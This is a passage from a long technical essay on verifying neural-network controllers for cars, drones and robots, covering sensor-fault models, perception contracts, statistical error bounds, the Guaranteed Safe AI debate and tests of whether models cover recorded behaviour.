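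The paper does not compare the verified networks with the unverified ones, but its results make this possible. With the surfaces covered, the seven verified networks drove safely in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the five unverified ones in 45 of 50 (90%). In the unmodified hallway, the verified networks drove safely in 47 of 70 runs (67%) and the unverified ones in 29 of 50 (58%). The training method made a much larger difference there. The six networks trained with the TD3 algorithm succeeded in 54 of 60 runs (90%), and the six trained with the older DDPG in only 22 of 60 (37%). These figures are rough, with ten runs per network, but they give little sign that a proof based on perfect measurements predicts how well a network drives with faulty ones.

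Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the failures in simulation by removing five rays near the corner. Four of the networks were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs, and had succeeded in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of 10 runs in the real hallway. The networks ranked in much the same order in both settings, so the fault model was roughly right.

These faults are hard to include in a proof. Any five of the 21 rays can fail, which gives 20,349 combinations, and the combination can change at each of the ten readings per second. A verifier could cover them all by letting every ray return any value from the true distance to the 5 m maximum, but that would include scans in which every ray reads 5 m, as if there were no walls. No controller could drive safely on such scans. Ivanov and colleagues did not reach the proof stage, because they could not train a network that coped with the faults even in simulation.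 The problem is harder for controllers that work from camera images, because no short formula predicts an image.

### A glider the size of a seed

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026), a more recent case study, shows how quickly the plant itself can become the obstacle to verification. The drones are a few centimetres across and shaped like the winged seeds of the vine *Alsomitra macrocarpa*. The wind carries them passively, which could make them useful for monitoring weather or pollution. A neural network controller has to keep the drone close to a target path.

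Kessler and colleagues developed a way to train the network for robustness and then tried to verify it with CORA and with Vehicle, a language for stating and checking properties of networks. The training improved both performance and robustness. The proofs were limited in scope, partly because both tools had shortcomings and partly because the drone's complex motion restricted how far the reachability analysis could go. The researchers conclude that their system differs substantially from the problems in the annual competitions, so a tool's success there is weak evidence of what it can do for a new vehicle.

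These results verify a model of the drone, and evidence from flights would be needed to show whether the real drone behaves like the model. Wind causes a substantial part of the motion of a craft that travels with it, so a bound on the gusts that is too low would undermine the proof as directly as the disturbance of 0.3 does in the halving loop.

### Can proofs about models assure AI systems?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending this kind of proof far beyond cars and drones, so that advanced AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In a cruise control proof, these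 parts are the plant's equations, the unsafe set and the verifier.

The main objection is that a proof about a model may not hold for the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the proposal, quotes at length Andrew Dickson's argument that any proof will concern a greatly simplified and uncertain picture of the world, and only over short periods. He also argues that a guarantee about the world would require detailed data on its initial state. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers formally verified its software, but this proved nothing about the landing itself, which could still have failed because of a defective transistor. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches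 reality closely enough. He would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong.

Defenders accept that the guarantees are about a model, but deny that the model has to be exact. It must include everything that can really happen, and it may include more. For example, a model with only the constraint that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. This also answers the point about initial data, at least in principle, because a proof can cover a range of starting states, as the cruise control proof does with starting distances.

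Dickson also says that the proposal's supporters promise failure rates of zero. According to the defence, weaker guarantees can still be useful. A proof might show that the chance of exceeding a limit is at most 1% or, more weakly, that an estimate approaches a valid bound as computing time increases. An operator could also deploy a system for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless a new proof is ready. All of these guarantees still depend on the model.

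The dispute is therefore about whether people can build a model broad enough to include the real system's behaviour but narrow enough to prove something useful. In the halving loop, allowing disturbances of up to 0.3 gives the correct bound |x| ≤ 0.6, which is useless if the danger begins at 0.5. The highway study is encouraging because its model allows any acceleration of the other car, irregular reaction times and weak brakes, and still leads to a proof for unlimited time. But it covers only two cars in one lane, and the uncertain quantities were known in advance.

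The racing car example supports the critics. Its model left out reflections, and wider bounds on the car's speed or position would not have accounted for them. Engineers can allow for uncertainty in a known quantity by widening its range, but they can't do this for an effect the model omits. The defenders propose monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a more cautious controller when observations fall outside the model's predictions. This helps only if the monitor detects the deviation early enough and the other controller still works under the conditions that caused it.

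One of the defence's examples is a table tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but adding three simulated springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The essay acknowledges that this simplification has no certified error bound. The example therefore shows that a rough model can be good enough for training, but not that it can support a safety proof, which would need such a bound.

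The defenders expect advanced AI tools to make building such models much faster, though the essay says reasonable people can disagree about this. It argues that the approach deserves serious investment, but does not claim that it is certain to succeed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". It adds that guarantees may apply only to some parts of a system, which would leave less for people to control.

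Learned world models, which are networks trained to predict the effects of actions, could reduce the manual work. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models which a verifier can analyse, and points to recent methods that measure how far a learned simplification departs from the original. The paper describes a research programme, not a working system. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that a world model's predictive accuracy does not show that it is safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or execution. A model can also predict ordinary traffic very well without ever having seen an emergency stop, the situation in which the highway network crashed 996 times out of 1,000.

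Engineers can settle part of this dispute for cars and drones by recording how the real system behaves and testing whether the model's sets contain that behaviour. Nobody has yet written down a set of possible consequences that could be used in such a test for an AI system that advises millions of people.

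## Modelling perception from data

No formula predicts a camera's images the way geometry predicts the readings of the racing car's laser range finder, except where a shiny surface spoils them. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, analysed a simulated electric car that keeps its lane using LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in images. Each image has 512 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 393,216 numbers. These numbers depend on the car's position and heading, the light, the road surface, the type of markings and other influences that nobody can list completely. Hsieh and colleagues therefore see no point in trying to prove anything about the step from the car's state to the image.

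*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that geometric bounds on the possible images work well for runways and marked lanes but work poorly in less structured surroundings.

The controller uses far less information than the image contains. In the lane-keeping car, LaneNet and the software behind it reduce each image to two estimates, the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. A verifier can therefore model these estimates instead of the image. Engineers fit this model to images for which they know the true state, so the model condition now depends on data as well as physics.

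### Error bounds derived from the safety requirement

One kind of perception model gives, for each state x, a set M(x) of estimates that the controller might receive. The system stays in a set S of safe states if two conditions hold:

- containment: for every x in S and in every environment, the actual estimate lies in M(x);
- invariance: for every x in S, every estimate in M(x) leads to a command that keeps the next state in S.

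Invariance involves only the controller and the plant, so a program can prove it. Containment involves the camera, so only data can support it.

In the halving loop, a sensor error e changes the next state to 0.5x − 0.5e. The next state stays within [−1, 1] if the size of the error is at most 2 − |x|, which is 2 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. For the region from 0.5 to 1, the safe bound is the smallest value of 2 − |x| in that region, which is 1. This calculation doesn't use the size of the camera's actual errors, so someone still has to check whether they stay within the bound.

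Hsieh and colleagues build their sets in the same order:

1. They divide the states into regions and collect at least 300 simulated images in each.
2. For each region, they fit a linear formula that predicts the average estimate from the true value. This captures systematic errors, such as a network that always places the car too far left.
3. They compute the distance from this average to the nearest estimate that would break the requirement, and take all estimates within a slightly smaller radius as M(x).
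4. They count how many estimates from a separate set of test images fall inside.

CBMC, a verifier for C programs, proved that the controller's code meets the requirement when these sets replace the camera and LaneNet. The sets are chosen in step 3 to make this proof succeed, so the proof is conditional on containment. The only evidence for containment is the count in step 4.

In the car study, the states covered offsets of up to 1.2 m from the lane centre and headings of up to 15 degrees, on roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. When the states were divided into 160 regions, the finest division, more than 90% of the test estimates in several regions fell inside the sets. Limiting the tests to two-lane roads increased the share inside the sets, because the estimates varied less. Near the lane centre, however, hardly any estimates fell inside them.

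The gap at the lane centre arises because Hsieh and colleagues required that a measure of the tracking error never increase from one step to the next. In the halving loop, the equivalent requirement is that |x| never grow, which allows an error of at most |x|. At x = 0.01 the estimate may be wrong by only 0.01, and at zero it must be perfect. Hsieh and colleagues consider the gap unimportant because the car is already where it should be, but the proof still does not cover the car there. Requiring only that the car stay within the lane would allow much larger errors at the centre.

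A match of 90% does not mean that the car is safe 90% of the time. An estimate outside the set may be harmless, because the radius extends only to the nearest dangerous estimate, and dangerous estimates in other directions may be much further away. The test images were also spread evenly over states and environments, unlike the images a car would see in real driving. Because of this second problem, Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the match as a safety probability.

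Their other case study, a robot that drives between rows of crops, gave similar results and contains a small example of how the property condition can fail. The robot must not move more than 0.228 m sideways, where it hits the plants, or turn more than 30 degrees, where its network becomes unreliable. The printed formula joins the two violations with "and", so a robot that drove into the corn at a shallow angle would count as safe. This is probably a slip, and it would not change the computed sets, which come from the tracking-error requirement.

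Later work calls such a model a perception contract. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers have built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing and used them to prove safety for the whole system. They check each contract against the perception software only on recorded inputs and outputs, because the software's dependence on the environment is too complex to analyse.

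A conditional proof can still show engineers what to test and where the system should not operate. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) presents an algorithm that refines a contract using both the data and the safety requirement. The algorithm was tested on an aircraft landing on a runway, modelled with 6 state variables, and a drone flying through a series of gates, modelled with 12. The analysis identified states and environments in which the aircraft can touch down safely, and conditions that might make landing unsafe, such as a low sun.

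### The worst error at every moment

Engineers can also start with a bound on the error and ask what happens if the error always takes its most harmful value. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compute the answer for every state at once. Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the edge of a runway, with negative values beyond the edge. The value V(x, t) is the smallest margin that occurs between time t and the horizon T if the errors do their worst. Over a short time step δ,

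V(x, t) = min{ l(x), min over e of V(x⁺, t + δ) }

where x⁺ is the next state when the estimate is wrong by e. At the horizon V equals l, and the calculation runs backwards from there. As δ shrinks towards zero, the rule turns into a differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which a program solves on a grid of states. A state with V above zero is safe for every sequence of errors within the bound.

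Lin and colleagues applied this to an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s along a runway whose edges are 10 m from the centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's offset p in metres and its heading θ in radians from camera images, and the controller turns the aircraft at a rate of tan(−0.013p − 0.44θ). They measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and chose bounds that covered more and more of them. If the errors stay within bounds that cover 99.68% of those measured, an aircraft that starts on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 s. With bounds that cover 99.7%, this controller can fail, but controllers with other gains (the two constants in the formula) remain safe.

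The aircraft stops turning when the two terms in the controller's formula cancel, so a constant heading error of 5 degrees makes it settle about 3 m from the centreline.

The 99.68% coverage is a rate per image, not the probability that a taxiing run is safe. At ten images a second, a 20-second run uses 200 images. If the errors were independent, about 47% of runs would contain at least one error beyond the bound. But a single bad estimate barely moves the aircraft, whereas the proof allows for the most harmful errors within the bound throughout the run. The analysis therefore understates the risk from rare large errors and overstates the risk from ordinary ones.

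Ordinary random testing has the opposite weakness, because it can miss unsafe states. Lin and colleagues also studied a lunar rover whose position estimate gets worse the longer it drives without headlights. For one of its controllers, they simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each state on the grid. These runs missed many unsafe states because random errors tend to cancel out, while the dangerous errors keep pushing in the same direction.

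If the controller is a network, the program needs bounds on its commands for all the estimates possible in a given state. Lin and colleagues computed these bounds with α,β-CROWN. In a simpler test with one obstacle, the set of states that NNV marked as dangerous was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large in volume as the set their method marked. The main limitation is the size of the grid. With 101 points per state variable, it has about a million points for three variables and would have about a trillion for six. The solution is also a numerical approximation, so it lacks the guaranteed rounding and enclosure of a flowpipe.

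### Conformal error bounds

The 99.68% describes only the images in one test set. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a guarantee for the next image the aircraft takes, assuming it comes from the same source in the same way as the images already measured. Suppose engineers measure the network's error on 99 images. Under this assumption, the next image's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so with a probability of at least 95% it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 measured errors. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

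The assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally probable. Images drawn at random from one large collection satisfy it, but successive frames from a drive do not, because a frame taken in fog usually follows another frame taken in fog. A new town or season also breaks the assumption. A new controller can break it too, because it steers the car into different states, where the camera records different scenes.

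Engineers can avoid the problem of successive frames by treating each run as a single data point and recording only its largest error. With 99 runs, the 95th smallest of these values bounds every error in the next run with a probability of at least 95%. If a worst-case proof then shows that the system is safe for all errors up to this bound, the next run is safe with at least the same probability, provided the rest of the model is right. The runs must use the controller under analysis and come from the conditions in which it will operate.

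This guarantee requires at least 999 runs for a probability of 99.9%, and at least 999,999 to limit failures to one in a million. The probability is an average over all conditions, so if the sun is low in 3% of runs, the bound could fail in every one of them and still hold in 95% of runs overall.

### Upper bounds on the probability of failure

Worst-case analysis is of little use for a detector that sometimes misses an obstacle, because in the worst case it misses the obstacle in every frame and the car never brakes. To prove anything useful, a verifier must account for how likely the misses are.

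Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how to bound a failure probability for infinitely many starting states. They group the states into boxes and divide each box into parts in which the network always chooses the same action. Let F(k) be the bound on the probability of failure within k steps. For any box that touches the failure set, F(k) is 1. For any other box,

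F(k) = the largest value, over all parts of the box, of p₁F₁(k−1) + p₂F₂(k−1) + …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and F₁, F₂ and so on are the bounds for the boxes to which they lead. Taking the largest value makes the result an upper bound for every state in the box. The finished model is a Markov decision process, a standard type of model that combines random outcomes with free choices. Here the free choice is which part of the box the system is in.

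In Bacci and Parker's experiments, the randomness came from faulty execution, with each action having a 0.2 probability of happening twice. Suppose a double push makes a pendulum fall from some states in a box, while a single push is always safe. The bound on the probability of falling is then 0.2 for the whole box. Cutting the box in two may give one box with a bound of 0.2 and another with a bound of zero. Bacci and Parker refined their pendulum model in this way 50 times, which increased the number of boxes from about 160,000 to 225,000. The analysis took roughly 50 minutes and covered only seven time steps.

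*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar method to VerticalCAS, the networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. A network verifier lists the advisories possible in each cell of the state space, and the calculation uses the worst one. It also assigns each outcome's full probability to the worst cell that outcome could reach. Splitting cells only where the advice changes reduced the time for the network analysis from an estimated 16,000 s to 656 s.

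In this model, pilots told to climb or descend accelerate in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The researchers chose this figure, as Bacci and Parker chose the probability of a double action. If real pilots err more often, the computed bound could be too low. Katz and colleagues also say their method will not scale to controllers that take images as input. For a camera, the probabilities have to come from recorded detections, which introduce their own errors.

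### Making detection rates conservative

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) study a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes only while its detector reports the obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into ranges, called bins, and estimate the detection rate in each. Suppose the detector finds the obstacle in 95 of 100 frames in one bin. At ten frames a second, five misses in a row let a car travelling at 20 m/s cover another 10 m without braking. The obvious estimate of the probability of such a run is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

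Earlier models used the raw rate in this way, but 100 frames are too few to determine the true rate precisely. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 0.887. Cleaveland and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level. The intervals for all the bins must contain their true rates at once, so they divide the permitted chance of error among the bins. With 20 bins and an overall confidence of 95%, each bin needs a 99.75% interval, and the lower end in the example falls to about 0.847.

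The interval still describes only the average over the bin. If the detection rate falls from 99% at the near end to 91% at the far end, a car at the far end misses the obstacle more often than average. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a logistic regression) to all the data, measure how much it rises or falls within the bin, and widen the interval by that amount, here 0.08, on both sides.

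| Assumption about the detector | Misses per frame | Five misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate, independent frames | 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 0.113 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Lower end with 20 bins | 0.153 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The same, widened by 0.08 | 0.233 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Raw rate, misses come together | 0.05 | up to 0.05 |

The last row matters most because the other rows multiply the probabilities of single misses, which is correct only if a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. Suppose the detector detects the obstacle in every frame of 95% of approaches and in no frame of the other 5%, perhaps because of glare. The raw detection rate is still 95%, but the probability of five misses in a row is now 0.05, about 70 times the most conservative estimate in the rows above.

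The method of Cleaveland and colleagues does not remove this source of optimism, because their model assumes that the chance of detection depends only on the current state. The state could include the glare, but only if engineers know that glare is the cause and record it. Dependence between frames also makes the intervals too narrow. If all 100 frames come from a few approaches, they contain much less information than 100 independent frames.

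The widening is large enough only if the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does. A smooth curve would miss a sudden dip at, say, 28 m. Cleaveland and colleagues state this condition as an assumption and report that it largely held in their tests.

### Emergency braking in a simulator

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11 and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They first drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s from about 210 m away, which gave 181,000 frames for the perception model. They then ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s, and counted any approach to within 5 m as a crash. The car crashed in 330 runs, so the true crash probability lies between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence.

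To stop in time, the car has to brake at an average of 4.4 m/s² from the start. If it loses one second to missed detections, it needs 8 m/s², which is close to full braking on a dry road.

The researchers computed a range for the probability of safe braking with four perception models and checked whether it agreed with the simulated runs.

| Perception model | Agreement with the simulated runs |
|---|---|
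| Confidence intervals, widened within bins | for every bin width |
| Confidence intervals only | only for small bins |
| Raw detection rates | never |
| Confidence range of the fitted curve | not for small bins |

The fitted curve alone had done well in an earlier test with an artificial detector, whose true detection rate followed a curve of exactly the same type. It lost that advantage with a real detector network. In the artificial test, the full method's ranges became very wide for large bins, but small bins leave fewer frames for each estimate and make the model larger.

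These results are good evidence that raw detection rates can mislead, but weaker evidence about dependence between frames. Each approach contributed about 360 frames, or about nine for every 5 m of distance, and neighbouring frames must look much alike. The full method's ranges still contained the true crash rate, but this could be either because the dependence was weak or because the ranges were wide enough to contain the rate despite it.

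The test also cannot show whether the method works for rare failures, which are the ones that matter for a car on the road. Even if none of the 500 runs had ended in a crash, the true crash probability could still have been as high as about 0.6%. All the frames show one red car in one simulator. The intervals account for the limited number of frames, but not for different conditions such as a grey lorry at night, so validation in a new environment needs a separate test.

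### Verifying through an image generator

Another approach replaces the camera with a neural network that generates images. A conditional generative adversarial network (GAN) learns from examples to produce an image for a given state. It also takes a few inputs called latent variables, which account for differences between images of the same state. The generator and controller together form one network that maps the state and latent variables to a command. A verifier can then bound the command over ranges of these few inputs instead of hundreds of thousands of pixels.

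The combined network is large, and the verifier has to analyse it at every time step. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) reduces the work by checking only a random sample of starting states, though it checks each one for every value of the latent variables. A statistical bound then extends the result to the other starting states. For example, if 300 randomly sampled states are all proved safe, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of starting states are unsafe. This bound applies to the distribution from which the states were sampled, so it may not hold if the system is used with a different distribution of starting states.

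*Action-Guided Reachability* argues that developers design latent variables to make the generated images diverse, while a verifier needs a small set of images that corresponds to what is physically possible. A wide range of latent values may produce images that no camera would take, and these can make the proof fail. A deterministic generator, which produces a single image for each state, avoids this problem. But real cameras produce many images of the same state, so a proof based on one image per state can be optimistic.

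In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) try to keep the variation while making it easier to analyse. They train a generator that has physically meaningful latent variables and uses only operations that standard verifiers can bound. The generator reproduced unseen frames more faithfully than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

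Their verification procedure also settled the entire state space of a GAN-based emergency braking problem, where the best earlier verifier had left 38% unsettled. This appears to be the camera-based braking problem that CLIPPER settled only in part. On a version with colour images, for which nobody had published verification results, the procedure settled more than 80% of the state space using the new generator. Cells where the system is found to be unsafe also count as settled, so these percentages measure how much the verifier can decide rather than how safe the car is.

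A proof of this kind covers the images that the generator can produce. Similarity to unseen frames is encouraging, but a generator that reproduces most of them well may still be unable to produce a frame with a low sun. No generator will match every pixel of every real image, but the proof still applies to a real image if the controller's command for it lies within the range that the verifier computed for that state. Engineers can check this on recorded frames.

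## Testing whether the model covers recorded behaviour

Measurements can show that a model leaves out something the real system does. Engineers run the system and check whether each recorded measurement lies inside the set the model predicts for that moment. Developers of verifiers make a similar comparison when they plot simulated runs over their computed sets, but this tests the verifier, not the model.

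### Simulated runs and measured runs

The halving loop with a disturbance, x⁺ = 0.5x + d with |d| ≤ 0.1, starting at x = 1, has reachable sets [0.4, 0.6], [0.1, 0.4] and [−0.05, 0.3] after one, two and three steps. If the verifier computes these sets but a simulation of the same equations reaches 0.45 after two steps, one of the two programs must be wrong. If it is the verifier, the computation condition has failed. If instead a sensor on the real system reads 0.45 after two steps, the verifier may be correct, but the model does not include everything the system does. Perhaps a disturbance exceeded 0.1, or the installed code computes a different command from the network in the analysis.

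Simulation cannot reveal an error in the model if the simulator uses the same equations as the proof. For the racing car, every run in a simulator without reflections would have matched the proofs.

The gap between the simulated runs and the edge of the computed set also gives a rough idea of how loose the set is. The gap can only overstate the looseness, because random runs rarely reach the extremes. After many steps, the exact reachable set of the halving loop is [−0.2, 0.2]. The state exceeds 0.19 only if the last disturbance is above 0.09, the one before it above 0.08 and the one before that above 0.06. If the disturbances are uniformly random, only one run in 1,000 meets even these three conditions. The largest state in 1,000 random runs is typically about 0.16, which leaves an apparent gap of 0.04 although the set is exact. With more uncertain quantities, random runs miss even more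 of the extremes.

### Reachset conformance

A test case consists of a starting state, a sequence of inputs and the outputs measured at each time step. Let y_m(k) be the output of test case m at step k, and R_m(k) the set that the model predicts for the same start and inputs. The model is reachset conformant with the data if

y_m(k) lies in R_m(k) for every m and every k.

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes covering recorded behaviour from conformance with the system itself, which requires the predicted sets to contain everything the system can do, for every allowed starting state and input. A safety proof carries over to the real system only if the model has this stronger property, which measurements can refute but not prove.

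A model can pass the test without being able to reproduce the recorded run. Suppose the halving loop starts at 1 and the next three measurements are 0.56, 0.40 and 0.26. All three lie inside the sets for |d| ≤ 0.1. But going from 0.56 to 0.40 in one step takes a disturbance of 0.12, so no single run of the model passes through these values. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) compares reachset conformance with two stricter requirements. Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce each whole sequence of outputs, and simulation conformance requires it to reproduce the internal states too. Under either stricter requirement, statements about the order of events, such as "after every warning, the speed falls", also carry over from the model to the system.

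Reachset conformance is enough to support the claim that the system never enters an unsafe set, provided the predictions start where the proof starts. A proof for unlimited time covers one step from every state in an invariant set, so the test has to restart the prediction at every measurement. In the example, restarting raises the required bound on d from 0.1 to 0.12 and the bound on the state from 0.2 to 0.24.

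### Finding the smallest sets that fit

A model that predicts "anything can happen" conforms with all data and proves nothing. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, therefore look for the disturbance and measurement-error sets that give the smallest predictions:

minimise the total size of R_m(k) over all m and k,

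subject to y_m(k) lying in R_m(k) for every m and k.

For a linear plant, this becomes a linear program. Subtracting the output that the model predicts without disturbance from each measured output leaves a deviation. The set of possible deviations at step k is the same for every test case, so only the outermost measured deviations at that step matter. If the disturbance sets are zonotopes with fixed directions and unknown lengths, both the size and the containment condition are linear in those lengths.

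In the halving loop with |d| ≤ w, the predicted sets extend w, 1.5w and 1.75w to either side of the undisturbed values 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The three measurements deviate from these values by 0.06, 0.15 and 0.135, so w must be at least 0.06, 0.1 and 0.077 respectively. The smallest w that satisfies all three bounds is 0.1.

Recording errors of up to 0.15, with no disturbance, would explain the same data. The optimisation selects the disturbance because the half-widths of the three sets then add up to 0.425, compared with 0.45 for recording errors alone. Because it selects for small sets, its choice is weak evidence of the true cause. But the choice affects what happens later, because disturbances accumulate in the state and recording errors do not.

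Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff extend the linear program to smooth nonlinear models and to all three kinds of conformance. In tests on simulated systems and an industrial robot, their models covered unseen behaviour more reliably than simpler methods did, with sets of similar or smaller size.

### A robot arm with a hidden delay

Liu and colleagues applied their method to a real robot arm with six joints. They recorded the arm moving under a hand-tuned controller for 33 minutes and 20 seconds and treated almost every sampling instant as the start of a test case, which gave 497,880 test cases per joint. They fitted six candidate models. The simplest described only the joint's motion. Others added a communication delay of 4 ms in each direction, the observer (a program that estimates the joint's speed from its position), or both.

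All six models conformed with the recorded data once their disturbance sets were large enough. Liu and colleagues then had the program choose the controller's gains and the disturbance sets together to minimise the predicted tracking error, and ran the new controller on the robot. The table gives the results for the third joint, where the original controller had a frequency setting of 20. The position gain is the square of this setting.

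| Model of the third joint | Size of predicted sets | Frequency setting chosen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion only | 0.0325 | 76 | no usable controller |
| Motion and observer | 0.0022 | 38 | no usable controller |
| Motion and delay | 0.0022 | 30 | succeeded |
| Motion, observer and delay | 0.0021 | 19 | succeeded |

The models without the delay led to gains so high that the real robot became unstable. Once the unstable runs were added to the data, covering them required disturbance sets so large that no controller could stay within the motors' limits. The original data contained almost no sign of this problem, because the second and third models in the table fitted that data equally tightly.

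The halving loop's plant shows how this can happen. In a model without delay, x⁺ = x + u + d, the best command is u = −x, which cancels the state and leaves only d. If the command takes effect one step late, the next state is x − (previous x) + d. A single disturbance of size 1 then produces the states 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and so on, oscillating indefinitely. With the gentler command u = −0.5x, the oscillation dies out, so a moderate disturbance bound can cover the effect of the delay and the model passes the test.

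Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that reachset conformance does not transfer stability from the model to the robot, and to the original tests not exciting the dynamics that mattered. They therefore repeat the whole cycle, running each new controller and adding its data, until a run produces no new violations.

### Robots that hit a surface

*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) studied robots that press against a rigid board. The model switches between free motion and contact, with separate uncertainties for each phase and for the moment of impact. Two three-joint robots struck the board at seven speeds from 0.1 to 0.25 m/s, five times per speed. Every run lasted two seconds and produced 2,000 measurements.

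The researchers fitted a model to ten runs of the first robot, five at 0.1 m/s and five at 0.2 m/s. The model covered every measurement in 15 runs at speeds between those two (0.125, 0.15 and 0.175 m/s). It did not cover the runs at 0.25 m/s, which is above the robot's normal limit of 0.2 m/s, because the force of the impact tilted the robot's mounting.

Adding one run at 0.25 m/s to the data made the model cover the other runs at that speed. Adding one run of the second robot to the original ten covered most of that robot's measurements, although it behaves very differently from the first. At one point the second robot's position left the predicted set by less than 0.2 mm for 0.05 s. Tang and Althoff suggest adding more test runs or widening the set by hand. Widening the set would remove this violation but would not show how much further the next run might deviate.

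### What a test without violations proves

Suppose a fraction p of all runs would contain a violation, meaning at least one measurement outside the predicted sets. The probability that n independent runs contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After n runs without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 3/n. A hundred such runs give a bound of 3%, and a bound of one in a million requires three million. For the 15 violation-free runs at intermediate speeds, the exact formula gives a bound of 18%, assuming the runs are a random sample of the robot's work.

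Here n is the number of runs, not measurements. The 497,880 test cases for each joint of the robot arm are overlapping pieces of the same 33 minutes of data, so dividing 3 by 497,880 would be meaningless.

The rule also requires fresh runs, because engineers chose the sets to contain the runs used for fitting. Scenario theory, a branch of statistics, gives a bound without fresh runs by counting the unknowns in the fit. If a linear program has q unknowns, at most q of the runs normally determine its solution, and removing any of the others would not change it. A new run from the same source violates the fitted sets only if it would have been one of the determining runs had it been included in the fit. With n fitting runs, the average probability of this is at most q/(n + 1), so one unknown and 99 runs give a bound of 1%. In the contact model, the sets for the impact and the contact phase alone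 have 28 unknowns, and the researchers fitted them to ten runs. The bound then exceeds 1, so this simple count gives no guarantee.

If a proof shows that the predicted sets avoid all danger, a run can be unsafe only by leaving those sets, so the bound on violations also bounds the rate of unsafe runs. But n runs without a crash would give the same bound of 3/n on the crash rate without a model. The model's main benefits are that a measurement outside the sets can warn engineers long before a crash, and that they can reuse the model for other starting states, longer runs or a new controller.

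The statistical bound does not cover such reuse, because it applies only to runs from the same source as the tests. Three hundred dry-road runs without a violation put an upper bound of about 1% on the violation rate on dry roads. If 5% of later journeys are on ice and the model fails on all of them, the overall rate is at least 5%. A new controller also changes the source of the runs, as in the robot arm example. Tests for a learned controller therefore need to be repeated after every retraining, unless the earlier tests deliberately covered a wider range of states and commands than any one controller uses.

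Testing components separately can reduce the work. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove that connecting conformant models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop preserves conformance, and they demonstrate their approach on a test bench for car brakes. If one component's model fails in at most 1% of runs and another's in at most 2%, then at most 3% of runs contain a failure of either model. Each component must still receive the kind of input it received in its own tests, and in a feedback loop the other components determine that input.

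### Checking a camera model in a new environment

The robots in both experiments had conventional controllers. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) deals with systems in which neural networks handle both perception and control. It combines conformal error bounds with reachability analysis to compute sets that contain the state with high probability, but it assumes the plant's equations are known.

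Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, also assume a known plant, and ask what happens to a guarantee when the camera's surroundings change. Their method has three steps:

1. They divide the states and the possible estimates into cells. For each state cell, they count how often the perception network returns each estimate, and compute a confidence interval for each frequency. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a Markov decision process in which each probability is known only to lie within an interval.
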